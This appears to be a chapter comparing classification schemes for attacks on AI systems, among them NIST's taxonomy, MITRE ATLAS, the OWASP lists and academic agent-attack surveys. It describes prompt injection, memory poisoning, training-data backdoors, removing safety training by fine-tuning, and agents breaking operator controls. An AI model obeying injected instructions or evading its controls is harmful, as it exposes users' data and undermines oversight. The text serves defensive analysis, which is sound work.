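Vassilev and colleagues note that this field uses "privacy" for the theft of a model's weights as well as the exposure of personal data, where general security taxonomies would usually say "confidentiality". In one class of privacy attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, and an attacker already has one person's record. Training reduces the model's loss on the training examples, so the loss is usually lower for them than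 for new ones. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if its loss is below the average for the training examples. If that average is 0.3 and the record's loss is 0.05, the attacker would guess yes and conclude that the person probably has the disease.

A defence called differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, and so limits what this attack can reveal. It offers no guarantee against someone copying the model, because it protects the training data rather than the model's weights.

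Researchers often assume a white-box attacker to see how a system copes with the worst case, but real attackers usually know less about the system and may not need to know more. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring pictures instead of calculating gradients.

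### Classifying a stop sign and 250 documents

The attack in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign is fairly easy to classify. The system is predictive, because the network assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of signs. The attack happens at deployment, after training. Its goal is an integrity violation, since the network keeps working but gives the answer that the attacker chose. The attacker needs what NIST calls "testing data control", the ability to alter the inputs to a finished model. The researchers had the network's weights, so it was a white-box attack. In NIST's taxonomy, these properties make it an evasion attack (NISTAML.022).

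The class also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. NIST treats transferring an attack from one model to another as a black-box method, so Wang and colleagues' sticker attacks on commercially sold cars belong to black-box evasion, NISTAML.025. The taxonomy doesn't classify attacks by their effect on the car's behavior, so a sticker that fools a detector for a few frames can have the same number as one that makes a car run a stop sign.

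The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment take more judgement to classify. The system is generative, the attack comes during training, and the attacker's capability is control of some training data. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or structure, so it is close to a black-box attack. The goal is less clear, but backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), which the index lists under integrity and privacy, fits better than availability poisoning. A user whose prompt contains the trigger gets gibberish, which looks like a loss of availability, but the model works normally for everyone else. NIST's chapter on predictive systems describes availability poisoning as damage to a model's performance on all inputs.

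Another analyst might decide that useless output matters more than the trigger and choose data poisoning (NISTAML.013), which the index lists under both availability and integrity. NIST defines availability more broadly for generative systems, as timely and consistent access to their outputs, which doesn't clearly rule out this choice. If the two analysts chose differently, the classification would fail the repeatability requirement that Howard and Longstaff took from Amoroso.

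### Overlaps in the index

The index contains 23 numbered classes under five headings. Four headings are attackers' goals, but the fifth, supply-chain attacks, is a route of attack. Someone who publishes a model with a hidden backdoor is using the supply chain to violate integrity, so the attack could go under either heading.

Several classes appear under more than one goal. Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the system's user, appears under all four goals for generative systems, always with the number NISTAML.018. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. A company that counted incidents by number would therefore separate cases of model poisoning by goal but combine cases of direct prompt injection.

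NIST deliberately lists some classes more than once because attackers can use one technique for different purposes. A class number alone therefore often doesn't identify the attacker's goal. The overlap does little harm if a report records both the class and the goal, much as Howard and Longstaff's chain records the action and the result separately.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe "fine-tuning circumvention", in which someone with control of a model removes its safety training by training it further, but this attack has no number in the index. On its web page for the 2025 edition, NIST has since acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins.

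### What falls outside the taxonomy

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Only some of the attacks described earlier meet this criterion.

| Attack | Closest class | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits in a GPU's memory | Model poisoning | Doubtful, because NIST places poisoning in the training stage |
| Malicious pickle file | Supply-chain model poisoning | Doubtful, because the code does not exploit how the model learns |
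| LiteLLM compromise | None | An ordinary software attack |
| Altered stop sign | Evasion | Good |
| False grid measurements and Stuxnet | None | No trained model under attack |
| Poisoned documents | Backdoor poisoning | Good, although the goal is debatable |
| EchoLeak | Indirect prompt injection | Good |
| Arup fraud | None | A person was deceived |

The taxonomy treats hardware attacks mainly as a way to steal models. The chapter on predictive systems cites research that used Rowhammer to copy a neural network, but has no class for using it to ruin one. GPUHammer might count as model poisoning, which one passage defines as directly modifying a trained model to add malicious functions. It does modify the model directly, but it adds no function and only makes the answers useless. The general definition also puts poisoning in the training stage, while GPUHammer changes the weights of a model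 already in use.

It is similarly unclear whether the taxonomy covers malicious files. NIST's description of supply-chain model poisoning mentions suppliers who add malicious code to a model, which seems to include a pickle file that steals passwords. But its example is an attack in which code interferes with the random choices made during training so that the model does worse on chosen categories. The section on supply chains limits the taxonomy to attacks that rely on "specific statistical and data-based properties", which would exclude the pickle file.

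NIST's taxonomy rarely treats deceived people as the targets of an attack. The 2025 edition discusses deepfakes as a way to fool face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies, some with masks or deepfakes. NIST counts these as evasion attacks. The same fake face would fall outside the taxonomy if it fooled a clerk instead of the software. NIST does recognize people as eventual victims, warning that attackers can exploit the trust users place in a compromised system.

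NIST excludes attacks on the platforms that run AI systems because traditional cybersecurity taxonomies already cover them. It also excludes design flaws that cause errors without an attacker, because they fall outside the research field it set out to organise. That field is already large, and by July 2024 a search of one online archive had found more than 11,354 papers on it since 2021.

The first reason makes sense for a reference work, because existing catalogues already describe stolen passwords and malicious packages, and a second set of names would make reports harder to compare. But the boundary is less clear than NIST's wording suggests. Vassilev and colleagues compare the weakness behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, an ordinary software attack, but include only prompt injection. David C's distinction between the two attacks supports that choice.

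The taxonomy's limits become a problem if a company uses it as a checklist. The company could assess every numbered class and still leave its GPUs without error correction or let one employee release $25 million. NIST does not recommend using the taxonomy this way. In the 2025 edition, it advises readers to consider the whole system, including software, networks and storage, but they have to look elsewhere for most attacks on those parts.

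### The draft of November 2026

NIST (2026) released a new draft on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. The 2025 edition's section on agent security was less than a page long, and its index had no heading for them. That edition placed attacks on agents under various classes for generative systems, such as "compromising connected resources".

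A separate index reflects how agents cause harm. An agent that reads a malicious email can spend money or delete files, and the number for indirect prompt injection does not record which happened. The disadvantage is that one attack may now have a number in two indexes, in which case organisations will have to agree on which to report.

The publication has also moved from the AI 100-2 series, which NIST now describes as "historical", and is now Special Publication 2400-102. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) keeps the general arrangement by learning method, stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The most visible change is that the draft writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions wrote "AI". The older index covered "Predictive AI and Generative AI", while NIST's announcement now refers to an "SI Attacks Taxonomy Index".

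The new term does not limit the taxonomy to machines more intelligent than people. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI agent" by its ability to act through tools and sets no minimum level of intelligence. It also refers to "highly capable SI agents", a phrase that would be redundant if every SI system were superhuman. Anyone comparing reports from before and after the change will have to treat "AI" and "SI" as largely the same category, or the number of attacks on AI may seem to fall.

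The same guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. Such incidents are not attacks, so a taxonomy of attacks does not cover them.

### A proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules that is rich enough to describe arithmetic, and that a machine could list, cannot prove some true statements. It appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a manuscript by NIST's Apostol Vassilev (2025), the taxonomy's first author. Vassilev asks whether any set of guardrails can reliably stop a system from answering prompts that its owner forbids.

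In this idealised setting, prompts can have any length and the system has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts, and a checker accepts a statement about them only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to the start of a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt.

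Vassilev then uses a version of Gödel's argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Choose a number *n* and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.

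Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Only the number *n* changes in this program, and writing it takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

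Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The checker cannot verify a particular statement about the length of computer programs, but a guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt. It can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that would output the request. The proof also takes *x* from the prompts that the policy blocks, so it does not produce a harmful prompt that gets through.

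As a counterexample, a museum's chatbot could accept only 100 approved questions about opening hours and tickets and reject everything else. No forbidden prompt would get past this filter, however it was worded. The chatbot would be much less useful than one that answers any harmless question, but the proof does not require the system to be useful. A theorem about the conflict between safety and usefulness would need to define usefulness in its assumptions.

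Real systems also limit prompt length, and Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could list the right decision for each. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all, but this is a practical limit and does not depend on Gödel's argument.

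Some coverage went further than the manuscript. TIC's en la Web's *NIST acaba de demostrar matemáticamente que tus guardrails de IA siempre fallarán* (2026) said NIST had proved that guardrails "will always fail". Vassilev himself concludes only that some prompts will get through, and he notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding them. He recommends searching for new harmful prompts and updating the rules to cover them. This is good advice, but experiments support it better than the proof does. Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacks, for example, kept finding wordings that worked.

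### Whether a complete list is possible

The proof has no direct bearing on whether a taxonomy can be complete, because a guardrail has to recognise each harmful prompt, while a taxonomy only needs a class for it once someone has found it. The class for direct prompt injection covers every prompt that a user writes to override a system's instructions, including those that no filter would catch. Adding a final class called "everything else" would make any list complete, although an analyst would learn very little from that class.

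New kinds of system are a more serious obstacle. Nobody needed a class for misuse when machine learning was mostly used to sort email, and attacks on agents became important only when models could use tools. Vassilev and colleagues say their terms are a starting point and not meant to be exhaustive. NIST plans to keep updating the taxonomy as new attacks appear, so an organisation that records an attack by its number should also record the edition.

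## Classifying by attacker's steps, by ranked risk and by mechanism

Each NIST number covers a whole attack on a machine-learning model. MITRE, a research organisation, catalogues the separate steps an attacker takes. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice for software developers, ranks the risks they should address. Academic researchers have sorted attacks by the part of the system they act on, their point of entry and the mechanism that makes them succeed. EchoLeak, the email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, is one entry in some of these schemes and several in others.

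### The attacker's steps in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal in one step, such as getting in or sending stolen data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. The catalogue also contains defences and case studies.

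An analyst could divide EchoLeak into four steps: the email is delivered, the model follows the instructions in it, confidential passages are collected, and an image request sends them out of the system. The analyst could then look for a defence against each step. Howard and Longstaff's chain also divides an attack into parts, but it uses the same links for every attack, while ATLAS lets the analyst record as many steps as the attacker took.

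ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies that November. EC-Council, a training company, more recently counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 defences. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, because techniques and sub-techniques together totalled 140 in November. MITRE (2026) credits the Secure AI project with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents and language models.

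One of the incidents behind this growth involved OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Sundar (2026), a research director at MITRE, published the organisation's investigation in February. According to *MITRE Corporation*, an online profile, the investigation became case study AML.CS0050 and added seven techniques. If so, a catalogue with well over a hundred entries had lacked seven needed to describe one agent. Analysts who filed similar incidents a few months earlier would have had to omit those steps or force them into other entries.

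MITRE also records how strong the evidence for each technique is. For example, it labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, which separates laboratory attacks from those that criminals use. The catalogue is less suitable for counting attacks, because a single incident is counted under every technique it involved.

### How OWASP ranked the risks of language models

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) writes its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* for people who build products on large language models (LLMs). It previously ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners, and for the August 2026 edition it also used incident records. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote makes up three-quarters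 of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that reaches the wrong people |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, packages and other components |
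| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training, including fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up costs or exhaust the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of instructions and other text hidden from users |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the databases from which a model retrieves text |
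| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Unsafe use of the model's output by other software |

Unbounded consumption rose four places on the list and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest. The entry for hidden context was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and covered only the developer's instructions. It now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved company policies, so the two editions' entries aren't directly comparable.

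The most informative differences between the vote and the incident data concerned prompt injection and misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them. The same argument could also be used to justify a high rank for any risk that experts fear but seldom see.

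Vulnerability databases are also an imperfect record of attacks. EchoLeak has an entry although nobody is known to have used it outside the researchers' demonstrations, and it would still have only one entry if attackers had used it against a thousand companies.

Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It rose only two places because the vote carried 75% of the weight and the record 25%. If both were scored from 0 to 10, a risk with 10 on the vote and 0 on the record would get 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, while one with 2 on the vote and 10 on the record would get 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.

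Misinformation, one of the risks on OWASP's list, doesn't require an attacker. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a serious security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The list therefore classifies what can go wrong with a product, whether or not anyone intended it.

The entries also overlap. EchoLeak begins with prompt injection and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information. It also involves improper output handling, which in the 2026 edition explicitly covers programs that automatically load outside resources named in a model's output. The overlap helps builders because each entry points to something different to fix, though it would be a fault in a scheme for counting attacks. OWASP maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and states which version of each it used.

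### A separate list for agents, and memory poisoning

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agent list covers models that act and have tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to trigger events elsewhere. OWASP advises that neither list is complete without the other.

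These classifications treat memory poisoning differently. In this attack, someone plants false or malicious material in the information an agent stores for later use. For example, an assistant reads an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and saves the new account number in its notes. The user deletes the email, but weeks later the assistant consults its notes and pays the attacker. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike training-data poisoning, but it can influence every later task that uses the same note, unlike an injected instruction that affects one answer.

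OWASP's agent list has a separate entry for "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06), while its LLM list puts injected text that persists in memory under prompt injection. An organisation that used both lists could therefore count the false account number twice.

In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) examine cars using a different OWASP list, which covers fifteen threats to agents. Their example system includes a personal agent that remembers a driver's preferences and habits. They point out that memory poisoning is possible only when a system keeps information between tasks, so a simple dashboard warning is not exposed to it.

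### Attacks on the algorithm, the software and the hardware

Banerjee and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the system they target. They study "compound" AI systems, which combine several models with databases, tools and different kinds of chips. An algorithmic attack, such as data poisoning or membership inference, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A software attack exploits the packages and libraries around the model. A hardware attack targets memory, processors or the connections between them, to alter data or to infer secrets from timing and power use.

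They use an imagined attack to show why these parts should not be studied separately. A malicious prompt exploits a bug in a software library, which makes the computer repeatedly read certain rows of memory. These rows are next to the ones that hold a model's weights, and the repeated reads flip some of the weights' bits, an effect called Rowhammer. The damaged model misclassifies objects, so the system gives a wrong answer.

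No paper has demonstrated this whole chain. The step from the bug to the flipped bits looks especially difficult. The GPU experiments used programs written to hammer memory, whereas an attacker with only a prompt would need a bug that happened to produce a similar access pattern in the right place.

Their other combinations are more realistic because they join attacks that researchers have already demonstrated. An attacker can infer the structure of a model's layers by watching how it uses the hardware, which makes it easier to train a copy on the model's answers. Someone who wants to ruin a model can first calculate which bits matter most and then flip them with Rowhammer. Banerjee and colleagues note that a few random flips may be harmless in a model with billions of weights, while a few chosen ones can be very damaging. An analyst who judges each attack separately will therefore underestimate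 both combinations.

Such combinations don't fit any one of the three classes. Banerjee and colleagues use ATT&CK to lay out the steps in order, so in practice their scheme classifies the parts of an attack better than the whole. Prompt injection is also hard to place, because the attacker uses only the model's input, as in an algorithmic attack, but the paper discusses it mainly alongside software weaknesses.

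### Twelve places to attack a robot

Liu and colleagues' survey of robots that run on foundation models (large general-purpose models) classifies attacks by where they enter. It divides the possible entry points into twelve surfaces in five layers, and applies this scheme to 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to 15 August 2026.

| Layer | Surface | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
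| Development | Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Incoming information | User's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Incoming information | Context, memory and retrieved text | 2 | 2 |
| Incoming information | Signs, labels and screens in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Incoming information | Sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Incoming information | Recorded state of the world and the robot | 4 | 8 |
| Decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
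| Decision | Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Decision | Commands, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | Movement and availability | 5 | 18 |

The entry point is the first boundary that the attacker compromises. If someone trains a backdoor into a robot's model, that boundary is the supply chain, even if a picture triggers the backdoor months later. If the robot then moves dangerously, the attack still doesn't count as an attack on execution unless the attacker directly controlled the movement or stopped the robot.

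The table counts surfaces that an attack affects later as well as those where it enters, so its numbers do not show where attacks begin. The attack column adds up to 149, or about 2.6 surfaces for each of the 58 records. Some of the 29 attacks on commands and tools, for example, began with a malicious instruction or an altered picture. The researchers also identified a main entry point for each attack, and a table of only those would better show where attacks begin.

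The totals show which parts of the robot researchers have studied, not how often criminals attack robots. Three-quarters of the defences protect commands, tools and skills, where a program can check an action before the robot carries it out. Liu and colleagues warn that such a check may stop an obviously dangerous movement but miss a poisoned memory or a false report from another robot. Only two attacks and two defences concern context and memory, although robots increasingly keep both.

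### One decisive mechanism for each attack

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) classify attacks on agents by the mechanism that makes them work. They screened 186 papers, security notices and incident reports available by July 2026, kept 98, and extracted 284 attacks from those. Two descriptions count as one attack if they differ only in the wording of a prompt, the model attacked or the harm done. They count as two if they differ in mechanism, in the kind of access the attacker needs or in how the attack is triggered.

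Each attack belongs to exactly one class, determined by its decisive mechanism. In the table, MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and a skill is a reusable package of instructions for a task.

| Class | What decides membership | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats outside text as instructions | 57 | 38 |
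| Tools, MCP and actions | The attacker manipulates a tool or its description | 70 | 21 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack cannot work without corrupted stored information | 34 | 21 |
| Multi-agent attacks | The attack depends on communication between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Backdoors | A trigger activates behaviour planted earlier | 19 | 14 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | The attack exploits how the agent runs code or operates a computer | 24 | 10 |
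| Skills and supply chain | A compromised reusable component is essential | 51 | 17 |
| Goals, tasks and planning | The attacker manipulates how the agent chooses or divides its work | 11 | 4 |

One source can contribute to several classes, so the last column adds up to more than 98.

The rule is to classify an attack by its cause rather than by where the harm appears. For example, one paper describes a backdoor that takes effect when an agent uses a tool. One of the two people who coded the sources put it in the tool class, because the agent misbehaved when using the tool, and the other put it in the backdoor class. It was finally classified as a backdoor, because the tool itself was sound and the agent would have used it properly without the trigger.

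This scheme and the robot survey can group the same attack differently. This scheme would list the backdoor that Hu and colleagues trained into agents under backdoors. In a robot, Liu and colleagues would assign the same attack to the supply chain, along with tampered components that contain no trigger. Truong-Le and colleagues treat instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a tool's output as one mechanism, but the robot survey would separate hidden instructions if one came from a retrieved document and another from a sign. Grouping by mechanism is more useful to a developer who wants to train a model to ignore outside commands, and grouping by entry point to someone deciding which inputs to monitor.

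The size of a class is a poor measure of real danger. The tools class has the most attacks, but prompt injection appears in the most sources, and a single paper that tries many variants can enlarge a class. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns follow from the definitions, such as that all 19 backdoors need a trigger and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread between agents. The scheme leaves out adversarial examples that do not lead an agent to act, so it has no class for a sticker that only makes a network mislabel a photograph.

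### How well the proposed defences cover the attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues also identified 452 safeguards and 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of these pairs had been tested. Protection was strong in 32 (11.5 per cent of tested pairs and 4.8 per cent of all pairs), partial in 107 and limited in 139. The 4.8 per cent figure is not a success rate, because untested safeguards may still work.

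In AgentPoison, a memory-poisoning attack from 2024, an attacker inserts malicious material into the collection of texts that an agent searches. In its developers' tests, filtering out text with unusual perplexity and rewording the user's query each gave limited protection at best.

Of the 452 safeguards, 388 are designed to prevent or detect an attack, and only 16 to repair the damage or help an organisation recover. This matters for attacks that persist. For example, deleting a malicious email does not remove the notes an AI agent made from it.

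### How often two people chose the same class

Howard and Longstaff required a classification to be repeatable. Truong-Le and colleagues tested this by having two people code the sources independently. The two coders agreed on the main class for 125 of 159 attacks (78.6 per cent) before any disagreements were resolved.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for it:

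*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each coder assigned classes at random but in that coder's usual proportions. The reported *κ* of 0.75 implies a *pₑ* of about 0.145, since (0.786 − 0.145)/(1 − 0.145) is 0.75. The two coders achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance, which is good for eight classes with closely related definitions.

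Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. The coders agreed 99 per cent of the time on whether a source had an empirical component, but *κ* was close to zero because nearly every source had one. Two people who always answered "yes" would have agreed about as often.

A larger problem is that the 159 attacks include only those that both coders found and classified. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records matched. The coders found the same attack and gave it the same class in 125 of the 367 cases, or 34 per cent. That figure may understate their agreement about classes, because many mismatches may come from dividing a paper's contents into attacks differently. It still suggests that another team starting from the same 98 sources could arrive at noticeably different class sizes.

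The coders agreed less often on some other labels. They gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time on whether a safeguard prevents, detects or repairs an attack, and 41 per cent on what exactly it protects. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning several surfaces to one attack takes judgement, especially when a single model turns pictures directly into movements. OWASP's comparison of votes with incidents tests whether experts worry about the things that go wrong, not whether two analysts would file the same incident under the same entry.

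### People and machines in one list

The schemes described so far mostly classify attacks on machines. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy and a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind on traps for AI agents list attacks on humans and machines together. A good argument for this is that an investigator could record a faked face in the same class whether it fooled a program or a clerk, and notice that the criminals were using the same method against both.

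A shared class can also hide differences that matter for defence. The Arup employee had doubts that he could have checked. An email assistant may act on a deceptive message without any check unless its developers build one in, and it may process thousands of messages before anyone notices a mistake. An organisation that classed both cases as "impersonation" would still need to record whether a person or an AI system was deceived before choosing a remedy.

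### One class or several labels

When each attack has only one class, the totals can be read as shares. Truong-Le and colleagues' eight classes add up to 284, and tools account for about a quarter of the attacks. The 149 surfaces in the robot survey can't be converted to shares this way. Choosing one class also makes the analyst decide what mattered most about an attack, which can expose a confused description. But it discards information, and the classification rule determines which information is lost. Under the mechanism rule, for example, the total for prompt injection doesn't show how many of those attacks arrived by email.

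Several independent labels preserve information that a single class would lose, but they require more decisions. If two analysts agree 80 per cent of the time on each of five labels, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all five in only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of cases. However, a dispute about the attacker's aim does not affect the record of how the attack arrived, whereas a dispute over a single class affects the whole classification.

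Truong-Le and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with one main class for the mechanism and separate labels for details such as the route in, the trigger and the harm. They argue that familiar terms mix these up, since "malicious skill" describes what carries the attack and "poisoning" describes how it works. For EchoLeak, the main class would be prompt injection, and the labels would record an email as the carrier, a later user question as the trigger and a data leak as the harm.

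The combination is the better choice for incident reports, provided that there are few labels and an investigator can check whether each one applies. Investigators can often establish from records how an attack arrived. But two trained coders with the same written rules disagreed more often than not about what a safeguard "protects", so that label evidently can't be checked in the same way.
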